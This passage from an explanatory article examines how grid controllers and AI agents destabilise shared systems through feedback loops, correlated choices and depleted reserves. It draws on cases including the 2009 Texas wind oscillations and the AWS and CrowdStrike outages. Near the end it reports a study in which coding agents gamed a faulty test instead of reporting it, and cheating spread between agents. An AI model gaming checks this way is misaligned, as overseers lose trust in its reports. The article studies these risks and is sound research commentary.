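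Firmer measures followed in 2026. In May NERC issued an essential actions alert asking planners to collect details such as the settings of backup power systems. In July FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December. PJM expects those standards to leave out ride-through, which should follow in 2027. In Texas, ERCOT's ride-through requirements for large loads took effect on 1 August 2026.

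Inverters, the electronics that connect wind and solar plants to the grid, also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards came later.

To ride through a disturbance, a data centre has to let it travel further into the building before switching to batteries, and some existing equipment cannot do that. The data centre's owner also bears the risk of a failed server, while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. These problems explain some of the delay.

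### What a learned controller would have to know

Suppose a solar plant installs a learned controller that can disconnect the plant before the relay does. The controller's reward counts income from electricity and the cost of damage to the plant, but not the cost of a blackout to anyone else. If staying connected for the next hour earns €1,000 and damage would cost €100,000, the controller should disconnect whenever it estimates the chance of damage to be above 1%.

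Training could hide the problem if the developers use recorded voltages, because a recording doesn't change when the plant disconnects. The controller never learns that disconnecting raises the voltage, and it can still pass every test that uses the same kind of recording.

To assess the effect of disconnecting its plant, a controller would need information on how much reactive power the plant is absorbing, how far the voltage elsewhere would rise without it, and how much of a rise the neighbouring plants can tolerate. In the example with four plants, the outcome depended on whether plant B could tolerate a rise of 2 kV or 4 kV. The controller would also need information on what could replace the lost absorption and how soon, because a manually switched reactor cannot help within a second.

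The measurements have to come from the plants themselves, not only from the transmission network. Albustami and Taha developed a method for predicting which events will make plants disconnect, and tested it on 185 events in four standard test grids. Using the voltage at each plant's relay, the method could certify that 110 of the events would set off no further disconnections. It could certify none using measurements from the transmission network alone, because 98% of the plants might already have been at their limits. A controller at Granada that received measurements only from the 400 kV side would have had the same difficulty.

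Better information helps only if the controller has an alternative to disconnecting, which it often does. In one of the test grids, the plants prevented all four further disconnections by absorbing an extra 73 MVAr of reactive power. In another, the voltage passed a plant's limit within 5 milliseconds of the first event, but the fastest equipment needed 20 milliseconds to start responding. Fast action was enough in 34 of the 60 events that threatened to trip a relay. In the other 26, the grid would have needed more margin beforehand.

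Some of the successes did not last. The method looked one second ahead, and in six of the 34 cases plants disconnected soon after that second ended. Looking two seconds ahead prevented this in all six cases but required up to twice as much reactive power. A controller that minimizes its intervention over too short a period would make the same mistake.

More knowledge could also make a purely self-protective controller more dangerous. If it can predict that its neighbours are about to disconnect, it can also predict the resulting voltage rise, and the safest course for its own plant is to disconnect first. Several such controllers could take a region's generation offline before any relay had reached its limit. Copies of one model would be likely to disconnect at the same time, much as data centres with copied designs did. The controller's objective therefore has to change as well, for example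 by charging the plant for the support it withdraws.

A ride-through requirement avoids part of this difficulty, since a controller that must stay connected within a set range does not have to predict what its neighbours will do. The relay would remain as a separate last protection outside that range. But the requirement has to cover the disturbances that occur in practice. If it covered only a single voltage dip, the controller could still disconnect at the third dip in a series, which is when most of the lost load disconnected in Virginia in 2024.

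## Controllers that are stable alone and unstable together

Controllers can also do damage while everything stays connected, if their combined correction of the same error is too large. Suppose two controllers each measure a voltage's error x, its difference from the target, and subtract 1.2x from the voltage at every step. One controller alone leaves x − 1.2x = −0.2x, so an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and soon disappears. Together they subtract 2.4x and leave −1.4x, so an error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, and keeps growing until something reaches a limit.

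Each controller would pass a test on its own. The loop gain, in the sense used for load shedding, is −0.2 with one controller and −1.4 with two. Because the gain is negative, the error changes sign at every step. The error grows whenever the gain's magnitude is above 1, as it is with two controllers.

### More controllers and older measurements

If n controllers each subtract kx from a shared error x at every step, together they multiply the error by 1 − nk, so it dies out only if nk is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.3, a single controller is well below the upper limit, and six are still stable together. Adding a seventh identical controller raises nk to 2.1, and the error grows.

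Delay lowers the limit on the controllers' total correction. If they act on measurements from one step earlier, they keep correcting after the error has gone, so the total has to stay below 1 instead of 2.

| Age of the measurement | Total correction must stay below | How many 0.3x controllers can work together |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 6 |
| One step old | 1 | 3 |
| Two steps old | 0.62 | 2 |
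| Three steps old | 0.45 | 1 |

Two controllers that each subtract 0.8x from a shared error x at every step are stable together if their measurements are current. If the measurements are one step old, each controller is still stable alone, but when both run, an error of 1 grows past 4 within six steps. A slower communication network could destabilise the system even if nobody changes the controllers.

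Dividing each correction by the number of controllers would solve the problem. But each controller would have to know that number, which changes whenever another customer installs a battery.

### Guarantees from gain and from energy

For more complicated systems, engineers can use the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. A system's gain here is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal. If two systems are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop formed by connecting them is also stable. As with load shedding, a disturbance D can then grow to at most D / (1 − g), where g is now the product of the two gains.

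The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each controller in the first example subtracts 0.5x. The voltage and the first controller, taken as one system, halve the error at every step, so a constant outside push of 1 raises the error to 2, and the system's gain is 2. The second controller's gain is 0.5. The product is exactly 1, which fails the test, yet the two controllers together remove the error in a single step. The second controller opposes the disturbance, but the theorem uses only the size of the signals, so its condition must also cover a controller that adds to the disturbance.

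Passivity takes the direction into account. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received and stored. For a passive device with input u, output y and stored energy E, E rises no faster than uy. When two passive devices are connected so that each one's output becomes the other's input, with one sign reversed, each receives whatever energy the other supplies, so their total stored energy cannot rise. If both devices also lose energy as they work, oscillations die out.

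The gains can be as large as the owners like, and more passive devices can join in the same way. Each owner can check a device without seeing anyone else's design, which makes passivity attractive as an approval condition. But delay can break the guarantee, because a controller acting on an old measurement may push the system in the direction it is already moving and so add energy to it.

### Why generators can share frequency control

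Thousands of generators correct the same frequency error every day without communicating. Under droop control, each one raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a typical droop setting of 5%, a 5% drop in frequency would raise output by the generator's full rated power. On a 50-hertz grid, a drop of 0.1 hertz (0.2%) raises output by 4% of rated power, so a 1,000 MW unit adds 40 MW and a 200 MW unit adds 8 MW, if they have that much in reserve.

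Frequency is almost the same across a connected grid and reflects the total shortage, so each generator reduces its response as the others add power. The generators correct only part of the error, settling at a frequency slightly below normal, where the extra power matches the shortage. If each were set to restore exactly 50 hertz, two generators whose meters disagreed by a hundredth of a hertz would work against each other, one raising its output and the other lowering it, until one reached its output limit. Grid operators therefore usually leave the final correction to one central controller in each area.

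Adding generators does not raise the loop gain either, because each adds spinning mass along with its correction. For a frequency error Δf and a droop setting R, the generators supply extra power equal to Δf/(fR) of their capacity. That power reduces the error at a rate of Δf/(2HR), by the earlier formula for how fast frequency changes. With H at 4 seconds and R at 0.05, the rate is 2.5 times the error per second, whether the grid has ten generators or a thousand. The seventh controller in the earlier example differs because it added a correction without adding anything to slow the system down.

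Most batteries and solar plants don't add spinning mass to the grid. If they replace conventional generators and H falls to 1 second, the rate rises to 10 times the error per second. In this simplified model, the longest fixed delay the grid can have without becoming unstable falls from about 0.63 seconds to 0.16 seconds. Batteries can respond that quickly, but only if their measurements and commands arrive in time.

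### Wind turbines and a power line in Texas

Electronic controls can amplify an oscillation instead of damping it, and in 2009 this damaged equipment at two wind farms in Texas. The turbines used conventional controls, not AI.

Utilities often install capacitors in series with a long power line so it can carry more power. The capacitors and the line then exchange energy at a natural frequency below the grid's 60 hertz. Resistance normally damps this exchange.

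On 22 October 2009, a fallen wire caused a fault on a line in south Texas, and breakers correctly cleared it within about 2.5 cycles. That left wind farms with about 300 turbines and 485 MW of capacity connected to the grid through a single 80-mile line with series capacitors (NERC, *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation*, 2011). Oscillations at 20 to 30 hertz began within 150 milliseconds (Bainy, *SSCI Studies using EMTP*, 2022). Turbine equipment failed about 200 milliseconds after the breakers opened, when the voltage exceeded 150% of normal. The voltage reached about 195% of normal before a bypass removed the capacitors from the circuit, a second and a half after the fault began.

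The event first looked like a known effect in which a generator behaves like a negative resistance at low frequencies. *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions* (Gross, 2010) reports that later studies traced the growth of the oscillation to the turbines' control systems. NERC describes the controls as only one contributor, alongside the electrical resonance between the generators and the capacitors.

A capacitor isn't a controller, so this case only partly matches the opening example. But the turbines had run normally on the intact grid, the breakers worked correctly, and the problem appeared only when one line was out.

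The existing protection did not help. When engineers replayed the event through a conventional overcurrent relay, some of its elements responded briefly and then reset, and manufacturers said that no relay on the market could detect the condition. A new detection algorithm took two months to develop. In a replay, it tripped 170 milliseconds after the oscillations started, although Gross had estimated that a relay would have to make a trip decision within about 100 milliseconds. The utility installed it as a backup and left the wind farms responsible for fixing their own controls.

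The strength of the surrounding grid can decide whether a plant is stable. ERCOT (2012) described another wind plant whose connection became half as strong after a line went out of service. Oscillations died out slowly while the plant produced 30 to 40 MW, and above 40 MW they could grow. According to Cheng, in *Managing System Oscillations in the ERCOT System*, ERCOT tries to find such cases in advance by looking for combinations of outages that would leave a plant connected only through series capacitors. It then scans the risky frequencies and simulates the worst cases in detail. Texas had three more events of the 2009 type in 2017.

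Even successful damping can cause trouble, as it did before the Iberian blackout.

### Prices as a feedback loop

Controllers can also form a loop through a market. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when customers pay the wholesale price of electricity as it changes every few minutes. In the simplest version, the market operator doesn't know how customers will respond, so it sets each price by assuming that demand will be the same as in the previous interval. A high price makes customers cut back, so the next price is low and they all increase their use again.

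For small changes, the size of the loop gain is the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply, where elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Suppose these elasticities are 0.6 and 0.5. A price 10% above normal cuts demand by 6%. The price then has to fall to 12% below normal to cut supply by 6%, and in the next interval it rises to 14.4% above normal. The ratio is 1.2, so the swings grow. If the elasticity of demand were 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6 and the swings would shrink.

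Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. Like the small-gain condition, this is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples, the ratio reached 2 and the market still settled because part of the demand did not respond to the price. A stable market can still fluctuate widely. Their upper limit on its fluctuations grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5.

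The next simulations covered single days, with prices that changed every five minutes. When more than 90% of demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without price response. In a second market, where roughly 70% of demand ignored the price, it was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different costs and preferences, so the share of responsive demand does not explain the whole gap. Volatility still rose with the share of responsive demand in a third set of runs that kept costs fixed. Forecasts based on several past intervals did little to steady an unstable market.

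These results come from analysis and simulation, and the model leaves out congested lines and limits on generators. The water utility that runs its pumps when electricity is cheap fits the model quite well, because the market operator doesn't anticipate its response. Grid batteries in Australia fit less well, since their bids state in advance what they will do at each price. Roozbehani and colleagues acknowledge that responsive demand may be worth some volatility when wind and solar output fluctuates a lot.

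### Two processes with plans of different ages

In October 2025, two copies of one program brought down a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, because they were applying plans of different ages. Neither copy was overcorrecting. Both were conventional software with the same owner and goal, so they were not separately aligned controllers, but infrastructure operators who run redundant controllers could introduce the same fault.

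AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the details. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly produced a plan that listed which servers should receive its traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans to the internet address records in northern Virginia. AWS ran three for resilience. The failure then unfolded in four steps:

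1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up of very old plans. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
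4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The main record lost all its addresses, and no Enactor could repair it.

The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. Checking the plan's age again as it was being written would have prevented the overwrite.

Much of the remaining delay came from feedback loops. The system that manages physical servers had to renew its claim on so many of them that the claims expired before it finished, which created more work. Engineers broke this loop by limiting new requests and restarting machines. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The servers alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing and restoring them. The extra load delayed the checks and triggered automatic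 transfers that took more capacity out of service, until engineers switched those transfers off at 9:36 a.m.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, could remove during such a transfer. That limit should help even when the health checks are wrong.

### What changes when controllers learn

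A fixed controller at least keeps behaving as it did in its test. The two controllers in the opening example could instead learn how much of the error x to subtract. Trained alone, each learns to subtract x, which is optimal because it removes the error in one step. Together they subtract 2x, so the error alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

If both now retrain at the same time, each learns that the other already removes the whole error, so its own best correction is zero. Neither then corrects anything, and the next round of training brings both back to x. If they retrain in turn, one continues to correct by x and the other corrects nothing. If each moves only halfway towards its new best correction, both arrive at 0.5x and together remove the whole error. The pace and order of updates can therefore matter as much as what each controller learns.

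*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's results can change when other agents update, even if the agent itself and the physical system stay the same. A utility's test of its own controller could therefore go out of date as soon as a neighbour installs new software. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), on local energy markets, warns that simultaneous learning can cause oscillations or leave agents stuck with a poor outcome. Its remedy is to give every agent summary figures for the whole system.

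It is less clear how often this causes trouble. A common precaution is to train agents with a shared evaluator that receives information from the whole system. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a simulation of carbon prices and the power sector, notes that this approach has shown no substantial advantage over independent learning in several benchmarks. Its main simulations used independent learners, though with cautious settings to limit the problem.

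### Learning controllers in one simulated grid

In the closest experiment to separately aligned controllers, from the Netherlands, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) trained battery controllers for three points on a simulated 18-node neighbourhood network (*Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*). Each controller learned only from its own smart meter. When the controllers were tested one at a time, the voltage left its permitted range less often. When all three ran together, they charged at the same time and pulled the voltage below the lower limit of 95% of normal.

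Each controller had learned to act strongly because no other controller was contributing during training. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, neighbouring controllers shared their intended actions and estimated voltages, then made small adjustments. This greatly reduced the violations with three batteries but failed with six. The second multiplied every action by a fixed factor.

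| Batteries | Factors that kept the voltage within limits |
|---|---|
| 3 | above about 0.5 |
| 6 | below about 0.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger factor suits a larger number of controllers, but their results and the arithmetic of the opening example suggest the opposite. No factor worked for both groups, so a neighbourhood that had found a good setting for three batteries would need a different setting after buying three more. The experiment covers a single small network, and the batteries failed by acting in unison rather than through a growing oscillation.

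Controllers that train together can do much better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained controllers for four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a simulated 141-node network. Each device received its own readings, its neighbours' voltages and a short summary of the whole system, and all twelve shared one reward. Without control, there were almost no violations of the normal voltage limits, but under tighter limits the voltage was out of range for an average of 8.7 of the day's 48 half-hour steps. A fixed droop rule for voltage reduced this to 6.0 steps, and the learned controllers reduced it to 4.9, 44% less than without control.

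That is an advantage over droop, but separately aligned controllers have no shared reward. In another test by Pan and colleagues, five simulated power companies each learned to bid for their own profit. Together they earned an average of about £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when all of them bid at cost. The 95% interval for that average ran from £291,000 to £500,000, far wider than for any fixed bidding rule, so the outcome depended heavily on the training run. The companies did not destabilise the grid, but the result was still bad for customers.

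More such experiments are likely because the computing time they require is falling. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark developed with transmission operators, lets several agents control substations and generators on one grid. Pan and colleagues report that training and testing its baseline agents took roughly 120,000 processor hours. Their own twelve-device training run took 79 seconds on a single graphics processor, while conventional software took more than 16 hours on the same task.

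Some researchers restrict what a controller can learn instead of relying on training to make it cooperate. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), each learned controller must lower its action as the voltage rises, much as a droop rule does, but it can learn the shape of the response. On a simulated university microgrid, these controllers did much better than no control on a day left out of the training data. The restriction applies to each controller separately, so an operator could check it without access to a neighbour's training data.

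## AI agents that draw on the same limited supply

Three Dutch batteries pulled down their neighbourhood's voltage when they all charged at the same time. AI agents that share a supply could cause the same problem on a much larger scale. A million agents each starting to charge a car at the same moment could overload the grid.

### How weak correlation adds up

Suppose that N agents share a supply and that, at any moment, each draws one unit of power with probability p. Total demand then averages Np. How far it strays from that average depends on r, the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 when the choices are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of total demand:

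N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. If 1,000 agents each draw 1 MW half the time, demand averages 500 MW and varies as follows.

| Correlation between any two agents | Standard deviation of total demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 MW |
| 0.01 | 52 MW |
| 0.1 | 159 MW |
| 1 | 500 MW |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any two households, but across 1,000 agents it makes total demand vary ten times as much as it would with no correlation. The agents form almost half a million pairs, and every pair adds a little to the variation.

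Grid operators normally rely on large numbers of users to smooth total demand. If agents' demands are independent, going from 1,000 agents to a million cuts the standard deviation of total demand from 3.2% of the average to 0.1%. But the standard deviation stays at about 32%, however many agents join, if the demands of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1.

The standard deviation does not measure how dangerous the correlation is, because very different patterns of demand can have the same standard deviation. Suppose a price signal moves every agent's chance of drawing power to either 34% or 66%, with equal likelihood. Demand is then about 160 MW above average half the time. Suppose instead that the agents act independently 90% of the time, but a shared fault switches all of them on or all of them off the other 10%. Demand is then 500 MW above average 5% of the time. Both cases have a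 correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 159 MW. An operator would see the first pattern every day and could hold reserves for it. A rarer fault might not appear even once in years of records.

### What makes agents choose alike

Copies of one model tend to respond the same way to the same information, even when it is correct. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine language-model agents one last chance to finish a job on either of two servers. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two. An outdated status report listed the larger server as down, but all nine agents also saw a record showing it had just completed a job.

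Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to the larger server. Six jobs finished, three failed and the smaller server went unused. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most jobs to the smaller server and finished fewer than six. Using both servers fully would have finished eight of the nine jobs. Nine agents choosing at random, each with a 74% chance of picking the larger server, would have finished 7.4 on average.

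Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did no better than the small models, so the weakness was not limited to old or simple ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the same choice even when told that nine agents were competing. But the crowding only mattered because capacity was tight. With six jobs left instead of nine, all of them fitted on the larger server and nothing was lost.

Agents can make the same choice because they share an input that carries no information about the task. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in an activity, aiming for a third of the group to do so. Each copy also saw an arbitrary string of characters as an identifier. When each copy had a different random identifier, the groups did about as well as independent random choice. When all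 four had the same one, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The models appeared to treat the identifier as a number and take part if it was low enough.

That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 under the variance formula. The average participation rate barely changed, so an operator monitoring only the average would have seen nothing wrong. Identifiers that differed but began with the same time stamp caused a different failure, in which more than 90% of the agents took part. Chargers with serial numbers from one production run could plausibly have the same problem.

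Telling AI agents what other agents will probably do can make congestion worse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. When told only which road had been less crowded the day before, the agents split fairly evenly, and the average trip took 64 minutes, compared with a best possible average of 60. Adding one sentence to warn that many drivers would probably switch to that road led about 96% of the agents to take the other one, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved more than an hour by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

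Human players who received the same warning stayed near an even split and averaged 62 minutes. Some habitually followed the advice and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80, so customers who hand such decisions to an agent could have longer trips because of the crowding.

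The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded one road even without the warning. How information is presented also matters. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of each other's behavior but not when they saw histograms, and under stronger coupling Claude agents did the reverse. A utility could therefore change how its customers' agents behave by redesigning a data feed.

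None of these experiments involved electricity. The closest real setting is probably the home, where developers are already testing language models that schedule appliances and car charging around electricity prices. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) evaluates such an agent one household at a time. If thousands of households had the same agent and the same tariff, their agents would all schedule around the same cheapest hour.

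### One faulty update in July 2024

Agents can also fail together because one company supplies them all. The best-known example involved conventional security software, not AI. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon product, and the Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had hit about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

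That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included machines that airlines, hospitals, banks and freight companies could not work without. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. FedEx, UPS and a container terminal in Gdańsk reported disruption. These companies were disrupted together because they had bought the same product, not because the failure spread from one to another. A map of who supplies whom with power, fuel or freight would not have shown that risk.

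A cascade then followed within Delta. Its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the number of changes, so the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, continuing well after its main competitors had recovered. A common-cause failure started the disruption, but the scheduling bottleneck, which was unrelated to the update, prolonged it.

CrowdStrike has since released this kind of update in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. Suppliers of AI controllers could do the same. Some of them control a lot of equipment; Kraken's software, for example, runs several gigawatts of it. But staging works best for faults that are visible on a single device. If a new charging model started every car ten minutes earlier than the old one, no charger would crash, and a trial on 1% of chargers would add too little demand for the grid operator to notice. The problem would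 appear only after most of the fleet had the update.

### Language-model agents and a fixed limit

Mori and Johnson tested how well language models share a supply whose limit they know. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to request one unit from a system that could provide one or two. Agents that requested a unit earned a point if the total stayed within the limit and lost a point if it did not. Agents that held back earned a point only when the others overloaded the system. The agents saw recent totals but could not communicate.

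The study covered 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8%. Agents that flipped a coin to decide whether to request a unit would have overloaded it in 31.25%. With three agents and one unit, the equivalent random rule is to request a third of the time, which would have overloaded the system in 25.9% of rounds.

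Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to the agents reasoning alike and therefore making requests at the same time. The overload rate alone cannot establish this, because agents that request too often will overload the system even if they choose independently. For example, four independent agents that each request 74% of the time would overload a two-unit supply in about 72% of rounds.

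The paper's other results fit that simpler explanation quite well. Three agents told to be optimistic overloaded a one-unit supply in 89% of rounds, and three told to be cautious did so in 25%. The measured correlation between agents was low in both groups. The scoring also encouraged agents to request often. When three agents choose at random whether to request one unit, requesting half the time produces the most winning choices and overloads the supply in 50% of rounds. The agents were told to maximise their score, while the 25.9% baseline comes from a rule that matches average demand to the supply.

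The evidence that larger models do worse is even weaker, because the runs also differed in the number of agents, the supply, the personalities in the prompts and the method of randomising, and Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals. The headline figure of 72.5% of rounds overloaded is also hard to reconcile with a set of large-model runs with four agents. In those runs, 19 of the 20 agents fell into a behavioural group whose members took part in overloads in an average of only 21% of rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. The headline comparison may have included other runs, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution.

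The models in these runs are also well behind the current ones. The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that these models did not settle on a safe rate of requests even though they knew the limit and saw recent totals, while a trivial random rule would have produced a safe rate.

### A reserve that ran dry when it could have lasted

A shared store can run down over many rounds without any single withdrawal looking excessive, whereas an overload ends when demand falls. Researchers studied this problem before anyone framed it around electricity. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

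In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) moved the problem to a shared energy reserve and looked for the point at which depletion begins. Four copies of one model each managed a household that produced some of its own electricity. After using its daytime surplus, each household was 2.75 kWh short every night, or 11 kWh for all four. To cover the shortfall, a household could draw on the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buy expensive power from the grid. It could also contribute some of its surplus to the reserve.

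The agents could not communicate, and each saw only the current state of the reserve, with no record of earlier rounds. Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, was to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt contained no instruction to preserve the reserve, but did include a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone.

Each day the reserve refilled by a·S·(1 − S/K), where S is the stored energy, K is the capacity and a sets the speed. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at aK/4, and slows as the reserve empties further. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only a. They measured how far the reserve fell below half full, as a percentage of the half-full level, and averaged this over 24 rounds to get the reserve gap. Each gap in the table is the average of ten runs.

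| Demand divided by fastest refill | Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

None of the three models drained the reserve when supply was plentiful, but all of them did once demand exceeded the fastest possible refill. When demand was 1.2 times that refill, the reserve was almost empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. This happened on average between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model.

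A decline like this is easy to underestimate at first. Suppose the households take exactly 11 kWh every night at a ratio of 1.2, starting from 30 kWh, and ignore contributions and wear. The reserve falls by 1.8 kWh in the first round, 2.5 kWh in the fifth and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and it is empty after the tenth. An agent that sees only today's level cannot tell that the fall is speeding up.

The depletion later increased the same households' need for expensive grid power. At a ratio of 1.2, more than 93% of the grid power they needed came in the second half of the run.

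They could have avoided it, since a central planner that set one policy for all four households kept the reserve at least half full in every case in the table. At full capacity and a ratio of 1.2, each household would have to cut only about 0.46 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand to bring withdrawals down to the reserve's maximum refill rate.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that households pursuing only their own supply still preserve the reserve if each round counts 95% as much as the one before, so selfishness does not explain the failure either. At 90%, the households drain the reserve, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce cases, close to Grok's results. The difference between the two rates compounds over time, so a shortage ten rounds away counts 60% as much as a shortage today at the first rate and 35% as much at the second.

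The language models therefore behaved like impatient households. They may have valued the future less, or they may have failed to work out how the reserve refills, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models. The benchmarks come from an approximate search over simple fixed policies, so they show that a lasting reserve was possible but do not identify the best strategy.

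Two of the three models were small, low-cost versions, and every group consisted of identical copies. The reserve had no power lines, voltages or limits on how fast it could charge. Its refill rule comes from fisheries research, where a depleted fish stock breeds slowly. A real battery does not charge more slowly because it is nearly empty, so the accelerating collapse may not carry over to batteries. The basic failure would still carry over, because any store runs down if users keep taking out more than goes in.

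### Rule-breaking that spreads

Agents that obey a limit on withdrawals when working alone may not obey it in a group. The evidence comes from programming tasks with a different kind of rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and told agents to report a task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

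Those two figures overstate the effect of the example itself, because the team instructions also included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats shown, a single one still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work also cheated. One likely reason is that the record showed them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

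None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any condition and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how agents controlling batteries or pumps would behave.

The experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves among other agents, even when its weights and the rule stay the same. In a power system, the equivalent might be a battery agent that sees in shared data that its neighbours exceed their limits and still get paid. Vaid did not test whether agents would copy this behaviour.

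### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct way to break up simultaneous demand is to randomise its timing. If 100,000 home chargers of 7 kW all start when a cheap tariff begins, demand jumps by 700 MW. If their start times are spread randomly over ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW a minute. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to include a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default. The delay gives the grid time to respond, but it does not lower the peak if all the cars are still charging after ten minutes.

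Random numbers also helped some language models. In the server experiment, giving each GPT-6.1 Sol agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, raised the jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.1. But Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in a third of cases. Giving every agent a rule for using its number worked for Haiku and Sol but not for GPT-6 Luna. Conventional code that applies the delay after the model has decided would avoid this uncertainty.

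Using models from different suppliers offers only limited protection. If four unrelated suppliers each served a quarter of the 1,000 agents in the first example, with a correlation of 0.1 only between agents in the same quarter, the standard deviation would fall from 159 MW to about 80 MW. Real suppliers' models probably behave more alike than this assumes. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice for more than 90% of identifiers, against 53% expected by chance. The traffic warning also pushed models from three developers in the same direction, though neither experiment tested groups that mixed models. The case for diversity is stronger for faulty updates, because companies that did not run CrowdStrike's software kept working in July 2024.

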